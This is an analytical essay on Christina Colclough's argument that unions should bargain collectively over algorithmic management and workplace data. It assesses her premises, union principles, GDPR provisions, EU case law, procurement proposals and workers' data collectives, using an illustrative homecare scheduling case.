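# Christina Colclough's case for collective bargaining over algorithmic management and workplace data

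## Who Colclough is and why she wants algorithms negotiated

Christina Colclough is a labour researcher and former trade union official who advises unions and governments on digital technology at work. She believes workers should negotiate, through their unions, how employers use software to monitor, score and direct them. The resulting contracts, in her view, should give workers rights over the data that employers collect and the conclusions that employers draw from it. She has argued this since 2017, first from inside the international union movement and later through her own consultancy, The Why Not Lab.

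Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, such as hiring, scheduling, monitoring, rating or dismissing workers. Examples include a warehouse system that plans each picker's route and a program that ranks job applicants before anyone reads their letters. The labour lawyers Collins and Atkinson use the term but warn that it can mislead, since human managers also use algorithms, for instance when they choose whom to make redundant. The digital rights group EFF, citing a manual by the European Trade Union Confederation, says 79 per cent of European firms use some form of algorithmic management.

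A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer, or an employers' association, that sets terms for a whole group of workers. It may cover one company or an entire sector. Its legal force differs between countries, but in most of Europe a union can enforce it against the employer in a court or tribunal.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, took effect in 2018 and gives rights to individuals. A worker can demand a copy of the data her employer holds on her, and the employer must tell her what it collects and why. Before introducing technology likely to put people at high risk, a company must also carry out an impact assessment, a documented study of those risks.

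### From the unions to The Why Not Lab

Colclough came to the subject from industrial relations rather than computing. She was a researcher at FAOS, the employment relations research centre at Copenhagen University, from 2001 to the end of 2007, according to the centre's profile, *Christina Jayne Colclough*. She then became general secretary of the Nordic Financial Unions, head of EU affairs at UNI Europa, and finally global lead on the future of work at UNI Global Union, a federation that represents more than 20 million service workers. Carnegie Council's *Christina J. Colclough* lists her title there as director of platform and agency workers, digitalisation and trade. She also led the Young Workers Lab, whose team built WeClock, an app that lets workers record their own working conditions.

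Colclough recalled in a 2023 podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, that people treated this work as science fiction when she began it. She left the union movement to study the subject more deeply, and by September 2020 she was writing as the founder of The Why Not Lab, which works for unions, public services, governments and what she calls progressive organisations. She is an advocate, and unions or foundations close to them published or sponsored most of her main texts.

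She has also served on bodies where governments discuss AI policy. The OECD's *Christina Colclough* lists her among the trade union members of its expert group on AI risk and accountability. In 2021, she sat on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, according to the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. She says she first noticed in such meetings that governments were turning to product certification, an approach she distrusts. More recently, she joined the board of the Partnership on AI, a separate non-profit, according to her biography in FEPS's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025).

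### The argument and its support

Colclough (2020) explains her reasons most fully in *Towards Workers’ Data Collectives*, an October 2020 essay that deals with data and consent. In the 2023 interview, she adds a point about managers.

1. Employers collect data on workers and derive inferences from it (profiles, scores or predictions about a person), and so know far more about workers than workers know about them or their systems.
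2. A worker whose job depends on saying yes to monitoring does not consent freely.
3. An inference from one person's data affects other people who resemble her, so rights that each person holds over her own data fall short.
4. Employers buy most of these systems from vendors, and managers often cannot explain them or say who is responsible for them.
5. Therefore workers need a collective voice over the systems, and that voice needs binding force.

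Premises 1 and 4 are empirical. For the first, Colclough has decent evidence that employers gather a lot of data. She lists the functions of software for monitoring remote staff, including automatic screenshots, keystroke recording and location tracking. She also cites research on Facebook job advertisements, in which the platform's algorithm narrowed the audience even when the employer wanted a broad one. Her figure of 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies using applicant tracking software is less reliable, since it comes from the blog of Jobscan, which sells help with getting past such software. Her evidence that workers are uninformed is mainly what they tell her. She said in 2023 that many do not know which digital tools their employer uses, which in Europe would breach the GDPR. She trains unionists for a living and hears many such reports, but they aren't a survey. The existence of an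 imbalance hardly needs a survey to establish, because the employer chooses the system and sees its output, but how wide the gap is, and where, remains unmeasured.

Premise 2 is partly a moral claim and partly a legal one, and it is the best supported. Colclough cites a 2001 opinion by EU data protection authorities and recital 43 of the GDPR. She overstates a little when she writes that the GDPR "clearly states" the point about employees. The recital covers any clear imbalance between a person and whoever controls her data, and its example is a public authority. The premise also matters less than it first seems to, because European employers can usually justify monitoring on another legal ground, such as their legitimate interests, without needing consent. It does rule out the reply that staff agreed to the monitoring. That reply matters more outside Europe, where Colclough notes that employers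 in some countries need only obtain consent. Australia and Thailand exclude employees from data protection law altogether.

Colclough's third premise, a conceptual one, is that inferences affect "people like you – those alive now and those not yet born." Suppose a retailer's software finds, in the records of former staff, that people with long commutes resign sooner. An applicant who lives far away then scores badly, although the pattern did not come from her data. She can ask for her own file and perhaps her score, but she has no similar access to the pattern, and the former staff whose records produced it have no reason to object. This is a gap in individual rights, though narrower than the premise suggests. In *Workers’ rights*, an article published a month before the essay, Colclough (2020) pointed out that the GDPR already treats an inference as personal data if it can be used to identify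 the person, and that a union can coordinate its members' individual requests at one company.

Colclough calls the fourth premise "managerial fuzz". Executives decide to acquire a system because a competitor has it or a consultant recommends it. The IT department surveys the market and buys one, and the human resources department uses it to hire or schedule people. None of the three groups is responsible for checking whether the system suits the workplace or is learning the wrong things. Colclough wants the company to name a responsible department, tell workers how and when that department assesses the system, ask for their views, and give them a way to report harm.

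This account of how firms behave is plausible and testable, but her evidence for it is thin. One chief executive told her that managers had no time to learn to govern their tools because the company introduced a new one every four months on average. She puts the share of systems that come from third-party vendors at between 90 and 96 per cent, but she also says a firm estimate is very hard and attributes the figure only to people "who have a good idea". Such hearsay supports no more than the claim that most systems come from vendors, which is enough for her argument.

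The four premises show that neither individual consent nor managers' good sense is enough of a check, but they don't show that the check must come from workers' representatives. A public inspectorate with access to the software could also provide one. Colclough prefers workers' representatives because, she argues, what is fair for the employer "is not necessarily fair for the workers", and the people subject to a system see its harms first. She cites the Netherlands, where the government resigned after officials had used a discriminatory system in social services. She says someone would have flagged the problem much earlier if representatives of the affected groups had been involved. Nobody can verify that, but the Dutch national ombudsman had criticised the authorities' treatment of parents years before the resignation, to little effect. This suggests that raising the problem earlier would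 not have been enough without the power to force a change, so the case supports giving representatives binding power more than it supports consulting them early.

Colclough's one piece of more systematic evidence is an OECD report, cited in *Protecting Workers’ Rights in Digitalised Workplaces*, that found the most positive effects on productivity and working conditions in workplaces that consult workers about new technology. The finding is a correlation, and firms that consult may be better run in other ways. It also concerns consultation, which an employer can ignore.

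Audiences often call Colclough a Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. She thanks them for the compliment and replies that the Luddites, like her, wanted the technology but wanted employers to introduce it differently. Her account is imprecise, since some Luddites did want particular machines gone. The comparison still fits her position, since the historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot".

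### The principles of 2017

The programme first appeared in writing as UNI Global Union's *Top 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection*. The federation announced it in *10 Principles for Workers’ Data Rights and Privacy* (2017) as a set of demands "to slot into collective bargaining". UNI published the principles without naming an individual author. Colclough says she wrote what became the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and on the ethics of AI, and her profiles at FAOS and the OECD repeat the claim. The ethics principles form a companion list, which unions were also meant to write into their agreements (OECD, *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*).

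UNI Global Union's data principles begin with the demand that employees and their unions should be able to "access, influence, edit and delete" whatever the employer gathers about them or through their work. In Principle 1, the union rules out consent as a legal basis for processing data at work and calls for a right to carry ratings from one platform to another. That right would matter to, say, a driver who loses the score her income depends on when she changes apps. Union representatives may see personal data only as far as they need it to represent workers or supervise an agreement.

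UNI makes its strongest demands in principle 2. Employers must inform workers before introducing monitoring and must assess the privacy risks. If someone suspects that monitoring may infringe privacy or dignity, employers must consult the workers, who may "call for a veto". The monitoring then stops until the employer has proved in writing that it respects both and the workers have approved it. The veto requires a suspicion of infringement, but it still gives workers much more than the GDPR does, because the employer bears the burden of proof and the workers make the final decision.

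Under several of the other principles, an employer may collect only the data that a stated purpose requires (principle 3), must explain the basis of important decisions such as hiring, including any data from outside the company (principle 6), and may not use location devices for continuous monitoring (principle 8).

Principle 7 contradicts itself. Its heading, that biometric data and personally identifiable information "must be exempt", reads as a ban, but the text underneath permits employers to process biometric data, such as fingerprints and iris scans, if no less intrusive means exist and safeguards are in place. A negotiator who relied on the heading would ask for something quite different from one who relied on the text. The heading can hardly be meant literally, since employers need identifiable information to run a payroll.

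Principle 9 calls for a joint data governance body whose members, including shop stewards (workers who represent union members in a workplace), receive training in data. Principle 10 puts everything into company or sectoral collective agreements, which sets the list apart. UNI names the GDPR, a 2015 Council of Europe recommendation and a 2017 opinion of the EU's data protection authorities as its inspirations, and much of the wording is familiar from regulators. The union's contribution was to turn such norms into terms that workers could enforce by contract. For workplaces without bargaining, principle 10 provides only that the employer should set up the governance body itself, but an employer has little reason to do so without a union to negotiate with.

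### From data rights to public procurement

In 2020 Colclough's focus moved from workers' rights over records towards a say for them over whole systems. Her September article divided the life of workplace data into four stages for negotiation (collection, analysis, storage, and deletion or sale) and called for co-governance, in which workers' representatives and management assess a system together before and during its use. The October essay added a longer-term plan for workers to pool their data in their own organisations. At about the same time, in *Digitalisation*, a report for the public service union federation Public Services International (PSI), she told unions that they would have to build their skills before they could negotiate on data.

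Tools for that purpose followed between 2021 and 2023. PSI trained bargaining officers to use an online Digital Bargaining Hub, a tool for negotiating data rights and a guide to co-governing algorithmic systems. Local negotiators could then start from existing material instead of a list of principles.

In the 2023 interview, Colclough raised an idea that follows from the fourth premise. In participatory design, an older method, future users help specify a system from the start. Colclough reasoned that workers will seldom get that chance if employers mostly buy finished products, so she asked whether to speak of "participatory deployment" instead. Workers and management would agree on guardrails when the employer installs the software. For example, they might welcome a tool that tracks the location of miners, drivers or home care workers for their safety, but bar the use of its data in staff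 evaluations and stop collection after working hours.

She offered this as an idea from a workshop, not a finished method, and it depends on two conditions. The first is that management is willing to talk. She recalls that in her years as a researcher, workers in Britain, France and the United States called management "they", while those in Scandinavia, Germany and the Netherlands said "we". She likens the first relationship to boxing and the second to dancing, and her proposal assumes the second. The other condition is that the employer can change the settings of a product someone else built, and her own account of vendors and baffled managers gives reason to doubt this.

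In her later work, Colclough looks for leverage beyond the single workplace. In 2024, after the EU had adopted its AI Act and as a new political cycle began, she asked for legislation on AI at work. It would make workers' participation in governance mandatory, require employers to prove that their systems do no harm, and give workers a legal right to reject a system outright. UNI had sought a similar veto by contract in 2017.

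Public procurement came next, though it was not new to her, since the PSI report had already argued that public authorities need access to and control over the data that their contractors gather. In their chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, a book from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), Colclough and Hannah Johnston, who studies human resources at York University in Toronto, proposed six conditions for public contracts:

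- transparent and explainable systems
- assessments of their effects on fundamental rights and the environment
- governance that includes workers and the public
- public access to and control over data and programming
- a ban on selling data or reusing it for other purposes
- training for managers and workers

Colclough and Johnston would prefer to have these conditions in the EU's revised procurement directive. Failing that, unions could negotiate them into purchasing rules and individual contracts, and public bodies could favour suppliers with collective agreements. FEPS's *Christina COLCLOUGH* dates the book to 5 November 2025 and lists her at a Brussels event on AI's power over decisions the same day.

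She returned to the theme in *Europe's €2 Trillion Lever*, which Social Europe published on 3 June 2026. She wrote it with Jan Willem Goudriaan, general secretary of the European Federation of Public Service Unions, which sponsored the article, and Simon Vinge, chief economist of the Swedish union Akademikerförbundet SSR. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, more than 14 per cent of the EU's output, and the three argue that existing law lets these bodies attach environmental, democratic and rights conditions to that money. Under their proposal, union representatives would help draw up the assessments of fundamental rights. The article does not mention collective bargaining.

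The fourth premise explains the appeal of procurement. An employer that bargains with a union may not control the software either, whereas a public buyer can set terms for the vendor while the vendor still wants the sale. But those terms cover only the public sector, so a picker in a private warehouse benefits only if vendors build them into the products they sell to everyone. Colclough and her co-authors hope this will happen, writing that public demand helps to decide which standards become market norms.

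## What unions should ask for in a collective agreement

Where no public buyer sets terms for the vendor, the union has to get them from the employer. A case that Johnston and Colclough (2023) invented for PSI's training of bargaining officers illustrates Colclough's advice on how to do this. In the case, a homecare provider uses software to write the rota for care workers who visit clients at home. The software is meant mainly to increase the number of clients each worker sees, and secondly to raise client satisfaction. It uses workers' past routes and clients' satisfaction rates, and it combines the best route with client "preferences".

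More clients per shift means less time with each and more stress for the worker. Clients' preferences can bring their prejudices into the rota and disadvantage workers from minorities. Workers who match few preferences may also get the worst hours and a growing share of the sickest clients. The extra stress follows almost directly from the system's purpose, and bias is likely wherever nobody filters the preferences. The claim about the sickest clients is more speculative, because it depends on the system giving less weight to their satisfaction ratings.

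### The four stages of workplace data

Colclough calls her four stages for negotiation the data lifecycle at work. The last stage, which she calls off-boarding, covers the deletion or sale of data. She wrote in 2020 that European law covers some of these demands, but that they would be new in most other places.

Much data collection is hidden from workers. Colclough wants employers to tell shop stewards and workers about each tool and data source beforehand, and to give them the right to reject a tool. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR provide for only the first demand, and they also cover data from third parties such as clients. A worker can object to some kinds of processing, but the employer may continue if it shows compelling grounds. The homecare union could therefore insist on being told that client ratings feed the scheduler, but it would need a contract to keep the ratings out.

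At the analysis stage, the scheduler turns routes and ratings into inferences, such as a score for how well each worker suits each client. Colclough sees a gap in the law here and wants workers to have the right to see inferences and to correct, block or delete them. A care worker can already ask to see a score attached to her name. Correcting it is harder, because a prediction that clients will dislike her is not false in the way a wrong date of birth is. Article 22 restricts important decisions made by software alone, but it may not apply if a coordinator genuinely reviews the rota before it goes out. The right to block is therefore the most useful of these demands, because a worker can use it by showing that the agreement forbids use of the score, without having to prove the score wrong.

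Where workers' data is stored matters because legal protection differs between countries. In 2020 Colclough feared that trade talks on the "free flow of data" would let companies move workers' records to wherever privacy law was weakest. The GDPR already restricts transfers out of the EU, but it does not require local storage. In their 2025 guide *The Data Lifecycle at Work*, PSI, the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Colclough ask that employers keep the data in the jurisdiction where the staff work. Their example is a compulsory app on workers' own phones that clocks them in within five metres of the entrance and stores the data on an Amazon server in India. Local storage secures only the protection that local law provides, so a union in a country whose data protection law excludes employees should compare that law with the law where the data would otherwise be stored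 before it copies the demand.

The 2025 guide also makes access a separate stage and merges storage with off-boarding. In the app example, staff may swap shifts for medical reasons, and the guide's question is whether all their colleagues can see the request. In homecare, the coordinator needs to see the rota, but the software supplier may not need the workers' names.

At off-boarding, an employer may sell or transfer data sets together with the scores derived from them. Colclough wants workers to know what is transferred and to whom, and to be able to object to the transfer or even block it. She wants them at least to be able to have data and inferences deleted once these have served their purpose, which EU law requires in principle. Since a Court of Justice ruling in January 2023, a person can normally also find out which organisations received her data, but only if she asks, and by then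 another care agency may already have her score.

### Two uses of existing law

Colclough urges unions to use two parts of the GDPR even before they have won anything in bargaining. One is the impact assessment. She wrote in 2020 that employers must consult workers when carrying one out, and that very few unions see these documents or know they exist. Article 35 is weaker than she suggests, since it requires employers to seek the views of those affected or their representatives only "where appropriate". *Digitisation in the public sector*, her 2023 report for the TUC, the British union federation, also overstates the law by treating all processing of workers' data as high-risk. An ordinary payroll system is unlikely to qualify, but the scheduler very probably would, because it scores employees and systematically tracks their work.

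The agreement should therefore specify what Article 35 leaves vague, by giving the union a draft of the impact assessment before the purchase, a right to comment on it, and a date for the next review. Access to an assessment is not enough if it is poorly done. A union representative told Colclough that an equality assessment in a British public service was "not worth the paper it is written on". It covered staff who might face redeployment but did not separate the figures by gender, disability or caring duties.

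The other tool is Article 15, the right to a copy of one's data. One care worker's file shows her own rota and perhaps her score, but if forty colleagues choose to share theirs, the union can see who gets the late shifts and the sickest clients. Colclough notes that a union that coordinates its members' requests will need lawyers and data analysts to make full use of the results. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights.

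The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, puts this tactic at risk. It would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, when a person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Data protection authorities want the test to depend on abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026), from the German employers' federation BDA, calls for a more clearly defined right of access to prevent abuse. A union that collects forty files to prepare for negotiations has a purpose beyond data protection, so whether it can still use this tactic may depend on the final wording. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

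None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. A union can protect itself by writing the right of access, and its own right to coordinate requests, into the collective agreement, because a change to the GDPR would not automatically remove them from it.

### Co-governance

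Data rights alone do not settle what the scheduler is for, so Colclough proposes co-governance, in which shop stewards and management assess the system together. They ask whether it fulfils its purpose, whether it is biased or unlawful, and which trade-offs they have negotiated. They also log predicted and actual outcomes, which stops management from redefining success afterwards. Suppose the homecare provider predicted that the system would add one client per shift without shortening visits. If visits then shrink from 30 minutes to 22, the union can use the log to show that the forecast was wrong.

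In her report for the TUC, Colclough proposes a governance body that includes worker representatives, local and central management, and staff who use the system daily. In public services, it may also include representatives of affected citizens. The body oversees repeated impact assessments, handles complaints and has the final say on technical changes. She does not say how it should vote. If managers hold the majority, the employer gives up little by agreeing to it, so a union should negotiate over the number of seats and a way to break deadlocks.

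Colclough has written lists of questions to start the conversation with management. Johnston and Colclough say in one passage that the 2023 guide has 21 questions and in another that it has 19. The version in the TUC report has 19, grouped into seven themes. The *Co-Governance Guide* that PSI, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Colclough produced in 2025 has 27, in eight themes.

| Theme | Questions in 2023 | Questions in 2025 | Main changes |
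|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and supplier contracts | 4 | 5 | Adds whether management informed workers and consulted the union |
| Responsibility | 4 | 4 | Adds whether the responsible managers can explain the system |
| Redress | 1 | 2 | Adds whether workers know how to complain |
| Data protection | 3 | 3 | Concentrates on legal compliance; drops the question on selling data |
| Harms and benefits | 3 | 4 | Adds access to impact assessments and expected improvements; drops the list of specific harms |
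| Adjustments | 2 | 3 | Adds access to the developers' responses, including compromises between efficiency and fairness |
| Training | none | 3 | Becomes a theme of its own |
| Co-governance | 2 | 3 | Adds a whistleblower system and the sharing of gains |

In 2023 there was only one question on training, about the skills needed to govern a system. The 2025 guide adds questions on preparing workers for new tasks and on helping those whose jobs disappear. It also has a question on how workers will share the benefits of the technology, for instance through higher wages, shorter hours or investment in training, which unions have always negotiated. If the scheduler saves each care worker half an hour of travel a day, someone has to decide whether that time becomes another visit, a longer visit or an earlier finish.

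The newer guide is not better on every point. A negotiator who uses it alone will not ask directly whether the employer sells workers' data, or how it monitors discrimination and more intense work. The last two are the main dangers in homecare, so the union there should draw on both lists. It might ask:

- Did management consult the union before it bought the scheduler, and what did it say the purpose was?
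- Which manager is responsible for the system, and can she explain why a particular worker got a particular rota?
- Which client preferences does the system accept, and who checks them for discrimination?
- How does management monitor whether visits get shorter or some workers get all the hardest clients?
- How can a worker challenge her rota, and who can overrule the software?
- Does the contract let the provider make the supplier change the system, how quickly, and at whose expense?

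Managers often cannot answer these questions immediately, so the 2025 guide advises stewards to agree a deadline for the missing answers. Johnston and Colclough suggest that technical experts and the people who negotiate supplier contracts may need to join the talks. The question about the supplier is the most urgent, because the employer's power to change software it has bought depends on a contract it may already have signed.

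### From questions to clauses

Turning a question to management into a clause creates a lasting duty instead of a one-time answer, and specifies who must act, when and for whose benefit. For example, the 2025 guide turns a question about who designed, owns and supplies the systems into a clause requiring management to inform all workers, before it introduces a technology, about developers or suppliers with access to their personal data. The clause is narrower than the question because it leaves out designers and owners without that access, such as a firm that wrote the scheduler's rules but never sees staff records.

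Colclough's bargaining recommendations for the TUC, which begin on page 14 of the report, include a similar conversion. A question about redress becomes a right to challenge any decision that management makes with the help of an algorithm, without negative consequences for the worker. She also proposes four clauses to add to the principles at the start of an agreement:

- Anti-commodification: the employer may not sell or transfer workers' personal data without their explicit consent.
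- Governance: all digital technologies must undergo periodic, inclusive governance.
- Responsibility: management is liable for intended and unintended harms.
- Explainability: management must be able to explain every system it uses.

The responsibility clause is valuable because it prevents an employer from blaming the vendor. The anti-commodification clause has a serious flaw because its only safeguard against the sale of workers' data is their consent, and Colclough insists in the same report that consent is no legal basis for processing data at work. A ban on sale, which the 2025 lifecycle guide recommends, avoids the problem. The explainability clause needs to be more specific, since "it balances routes and preferences" would count as an explanation of the homecare system. It would be more useful if it required a manager to tell a worker why she got her particular rota.

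Colclough sets these principles beside recommendations on transparency, data rights and inclusive governance. She also suggests bargaining over training, surveillance through apps on private devices outside working hours, and the union's right to organise remote staff. She based the report on interviews with unions and workplace representatives in late 2022. Many interviewees, she says, described the effects of digital systems without raising data or governance, so the clauses reflect her diagnosis of the problem more than the interviewees' demands.

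Negotiators can find wording that others have already used in PSI's Digital Bargaining Hub, a free online database. It opened in April 2023 with around 140 clauses, according to Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining*. It now covers eight themes and 28 sub-themes in English, French and Spanish, and users can search it by country, sector or keyword, according to Public Services International's *Digitalisation Resources*. Some entries are model language or union guidance, so negotiators looking for a precedent to cite should check the document type.

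One precedent in the Hub is a 2023 agreement at Queen's University in Canada, which requires the university to log all active electronic monitoring of faculty members and share the log with their union at least once a year. The log records who approved the monitoring, how long it lasted, who had access to the data, and where and for how long the university keeps it. A New Zealand health agreement from the same year, also listed by Public Services International, lets workers refuse to give biometric data without penalty. The employer must delete such data when a worker leaves and tell the worker it has done so.

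A second PSI resource, the Negotiating Data Rights tool, helps stewards work out what to bargain about. Its four parts cover the systems in use, the sources of data, profiling and automated decisions, and third parties' access. At each step, stewards record what they learn in a spreadsheet and check their national law. If the law gives them a right, the tool prompts them to use it. If not, it offers ideas for a clause.

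For the homecare scheduler, the clauses might read as follows. They are illustrations, not terms from an existing agreement.

1. *Use of data.* The employer may use route and visit data to plan rotas and pay for travel. It may not use these data, or any score derived from them, to appraise, discipline or dismiss a worker.
2. *Workload.* The employer will not schedule a visit shorter than the client's care plan requires, or more than [number] visits in a shift.
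3. *Preferences.* The system may consider the client's language and a wish for a carer of the same sex for intimate care. It may not use any other preference about a worker's personal characteristics.
4. *Joint review.* Before launch and every six months afterwards, a committee with equal numbers from each side will compare how the system distributes hours and clients among groups of workers. If it finds an unjustified difference, the employer will switch off the preference function until the supplier has corrected it. The employer will not sign or renew a supply contract without the right to demand such corrections.

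The workload clause may protect care workers best, even though it doesn't concern data rights, because it limits the workload that the provider bought the software to increase. Colclough describes her recommendations as a supplement to existing union demands, and in this case unions should put the older kind of demand first.

### How far EU law lets an agreement go

Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to set more specific rules on employees' data "by law or by collective agreements". The rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly when they are monitored. The Court of Justice of the EU limited this freedom in *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23) in December 2024.

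A German company agreed with its works council, the elected body that represents employees, to introduce the personnel software Workday. During the test phase, the agreement allowed the company to transfer only listed data, such as names and work email addresses. The works council's chairman then sued, claiming that the company had also sent his pay details, tax number, marital status and other data to its parent's server in the United States.

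The Court held that data processing under a collective agreement must still meet the GDPR's general requirements, especially that the processing be necessary for its purpose. National courts may fully review whether it does and must disregard any clause that falls short. The judges accepted that unions and employers usually know the workplace well, but held that they may not make compromises for economic or practical reasons that undermine the protection of workers' data.

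Most of Colclough's demands are safe from this ruling, because an employer that promises to collect less data, keep it at home or ask the union first does not loosen the law's requirements. Agreements that permit monitoring are more open to legal challenge. When bargaining over shared gains, the homecare union may therefore claim part of the savings from a lawful scheduler, but it cannot accept unnecessary tracking in exchange for a pay rise and expect a court to uphold the deal.

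It is still unclear exactly where necessity ends. Bird & Bird's *Germany* explains that the German Federal Labour Court later awarded the chairman compensation but did not examine the agreement, because he had narrowed his claim. For the homecare union, this uncertainty particularly affects the joint review. To find out whether the scheduler disadvantages ethnic minorities, the committee needs data on ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects especially strictly. But that article allows a collective agreement to authorise such processing for employment law purposes, if national law permits it and there are appropriate safeguards. The clause should therefore specify who may see these data and limit their use to the review.

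## Pooling workers' data under workers' control

Even in a joint review, the union depends on figures from the employer's system, and Colclough wants workers eventually to have their own. In her October 2020 essay, she proposes a workers' data collective, where workers would pool data about their work and the collective would govern it on their behalf. She calls this her "data collective dream" and concedes that the necessary laws and institutions are mostly missing.

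Unions would first win the lifecycle rights, because workers can pool only what they can get hold of. The collective would then work like this:

1. Each worker decides what to contribute. It might be work records such as hours, wages and location, the employer's inferences about her, or data she gathers herself with an app.
2. Members elect a governing board. The collective's statutes set the purposes for which the board may use the data, and members can change them by vote.
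3. Staff organise and analyse the data, and the collective uses the results in campaigns or legal claims.
4. A public regulator audits the collective, settles disputes over broken rules and enforces the law.

The EU has since supplied part of the missing law through its Data Governance Act, which took effect in September 2023. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, describes it as the first legislation that enables third parties to govern data on people's behalf. Colclough also wants a transnational authority, made up of national ones, for collectives with members in several countries. She suggests placing it within the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The ILO is poorly equipped for this because it cannot audit or fine a private body, and employers' representatives hold a quarter of the seats on its Governing Body. It does check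 whether governments keep the conventions they have ratified, so her other suggestion, an ILO convention on workers' data rights, suits it better.

### Finding unpaid hours

Colclough's main example is wage theft, in which an employer fails to pay for hours that people have worked. The collective would compare hours worked with hours paid. Here are invented figures for four care workers at one agency in one week:

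| Worker | Journeys between clients | Hours worked | Hours paid | Unpaid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 38.5 | 36 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 34 | 32 | 2 |

From her own record alone, worker B might think her missing hour was a payroll error. Comparing all four records shows a gap of exactly 15 minutes per journey, which suggests that the agency does not pay for travel. If the law or their contracts count travel as working time, the agency owes the four workers €77 for the week, at €14 an hour.

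The hours could come from WeClock, the app from Colclough's time at UNI. It logs location and movement through the phone's sensors, and the data stay on the phone unless the worker shares them, according to WeClock's *Privacy policy*. The New York trial that Colclough describes in the essay concerned infection risk during the pandemic, not pay. Dan Calacci of the MIT Media Lab used the app's data to show how often workers came within six feet of one another on the same day, which could indicate that risk.

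A later trial came closer to the wage check. In *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025) adapted WeClock with a non-profit affiliated with the American health union 1199SEIU. Thirteen home care workers in New York State used it for four to eight weeks. The trial revealed two pay problems. For one worker, the app's record, the employer's record and the payslip differed by about 30 minutes. Another noticed while uploading her payslips that her agency had not paid her holiday overtime.

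Both discoveries came from one worker's own records rather than pooled data. Pooling could hardly have contributed, since 11 of the workers had eight agencies between them. The app also recorded one woman's shifts as later and shorter than they were, perhaps because of a poor internet connection. In the invented example, an app that missed ten minutes of every journey would leave out two thirds of the unpaid time. The researchers paid $10 for each week of data and chased missing entries, but only a few workers uploaded timesheets. One organiser thought it would take data from hundreds of workers to represent the region.

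Pooling produced a clear result at Shipt, an American shopping delivery company. In the summer of 2020, hundreds of its workers texted screenshots of their pay to a bot that Calacci had helped to build. The combined data showed that a new algorithm had significantly cut pay for 41 per cent of the workers in the study, Calacci told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022). No single worker could have established that, but the project needed neither an elected board nor a regulator, so a union with one urgent question may do better with a temporary pool. Colclough's permanent body makes more sense for questions that need years of records or data from many employers.

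### What workers can put into the pool

Colclough would let workers add their employer's inferences about them to the pool, at least until the law bans such inferences. The GDPR's right to data portability (Article 20) does not cover them. It lets a person receive, in machine-readable form, the data she has "provided" to an organisation. The EU's data protection authorities read this to include data observed from her activity, such as location logs, but not anything the organisation infers from it. The right also applies only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract, so an employer that justifies monitoring by its legitimate interests can refuse to port even the raw logs.

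The right of access covers inferences about the worker, and she can pass her copy on. But the employer may send it in any common electronic format, and a collective that receives 400 PDF files would have to enter a lot of data by hand. The collective agreement could solve this by requiring the employer to export a worker's data and scores in machine-readable form whenever she asks.

In *Data intermediaries* (2025), a response to a government call for evidence, Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) says its unions have reported no case of a worker using data portability. It proposes a law giving unions the right to all the data an employer collects on their members and uses for AI decisions. The employer would have two months to supply the data, in anonymised form unless the members agreed otherwise in writing, and any member could opt out. This would spare a union hundreds of individual requests.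 However, the draft covers data "collected by an employer", and an employer could argue that it produced a worker's score rather than collected it, so the draft should name inferences explicitly if the TUC wants them included.

A wider right of access makes it easier to collect too much data. Colclough lists data minimisation among the collective's principles, but the data she suggests workers could contribute includes age, gender, education, speed of work and length of commute, and the purposes may change later. Under the GDPR, an organisation must specify its purpose when it collects data and collect only what that purpose requires. Keeping a general store of workers' data in case it proves useful would break these rules.

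A collective could comply by running a separate pool for each campaign. The wage check in the example needs journeys, hours and payslips, but not workers' age or education. Ming and colleagues likewise suggest a tool that an organisation could adapt to collect only what a given campaign requires. However, the collective would have to give up some of the long-term records that justify a permanent body. A campaign against discrimination would also need sensitive data, such as workers' gender to identify a gender gap.

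### Who governs the pool and who bears the risk

Board members could be workers who contribute data or, Colclough writes, outside experts in data governance. The choice affects how much control the collective's members have. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 taxonomy, similarly rates members' power in data trusts, where trustees manage data for others, by whether members can instruct the trustee or only leave. A worker who can only leave can withhold her future data, but the collective has already analysed the data she contributed.

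Colclough also wants the statutes to contain red lines that the board must enforce, with an internal complaints procedure for members. One red line could bar access for union-busting firms, their intermediaries and their known partners. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) describes how the union-avoidance industry uses workers' data against them. But a red line binds only the collective, so a hostile employer could still obtain the data through a security breach, from a disloyal member, or by court order in a lawsuit the collective brings over unpaid wages.

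Another red line could rule out predictive analytics. This would stop the collective from doing to workers what Colclough accuses employers of doing, but it would also stop unions from using predictions to help their members. *Empowering workers with data* (2024), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, cites a representative of Sweden's largest union who hoped to use algorithms to predict lay-offs and prepare members for them. A narrower rule against predictions about individuals would allow that.

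Workers have the most to lose if the data leak. An employer already has its own records, but the pool may also show a second job, a health problem or a complaint about a manager. In the New York trial, one care worker feared her journal could get someone fired, because agencies discourage carers from doing unpaid extras for clients. Others worried more that the location data could reveal their clients' addresses. The researchers let workers choose which data to send, but all the workers chose automatic upload once it was available. Individual choice is therefore a weak safeguard, which supports Colclough's case for a board that decides on members' behalf.

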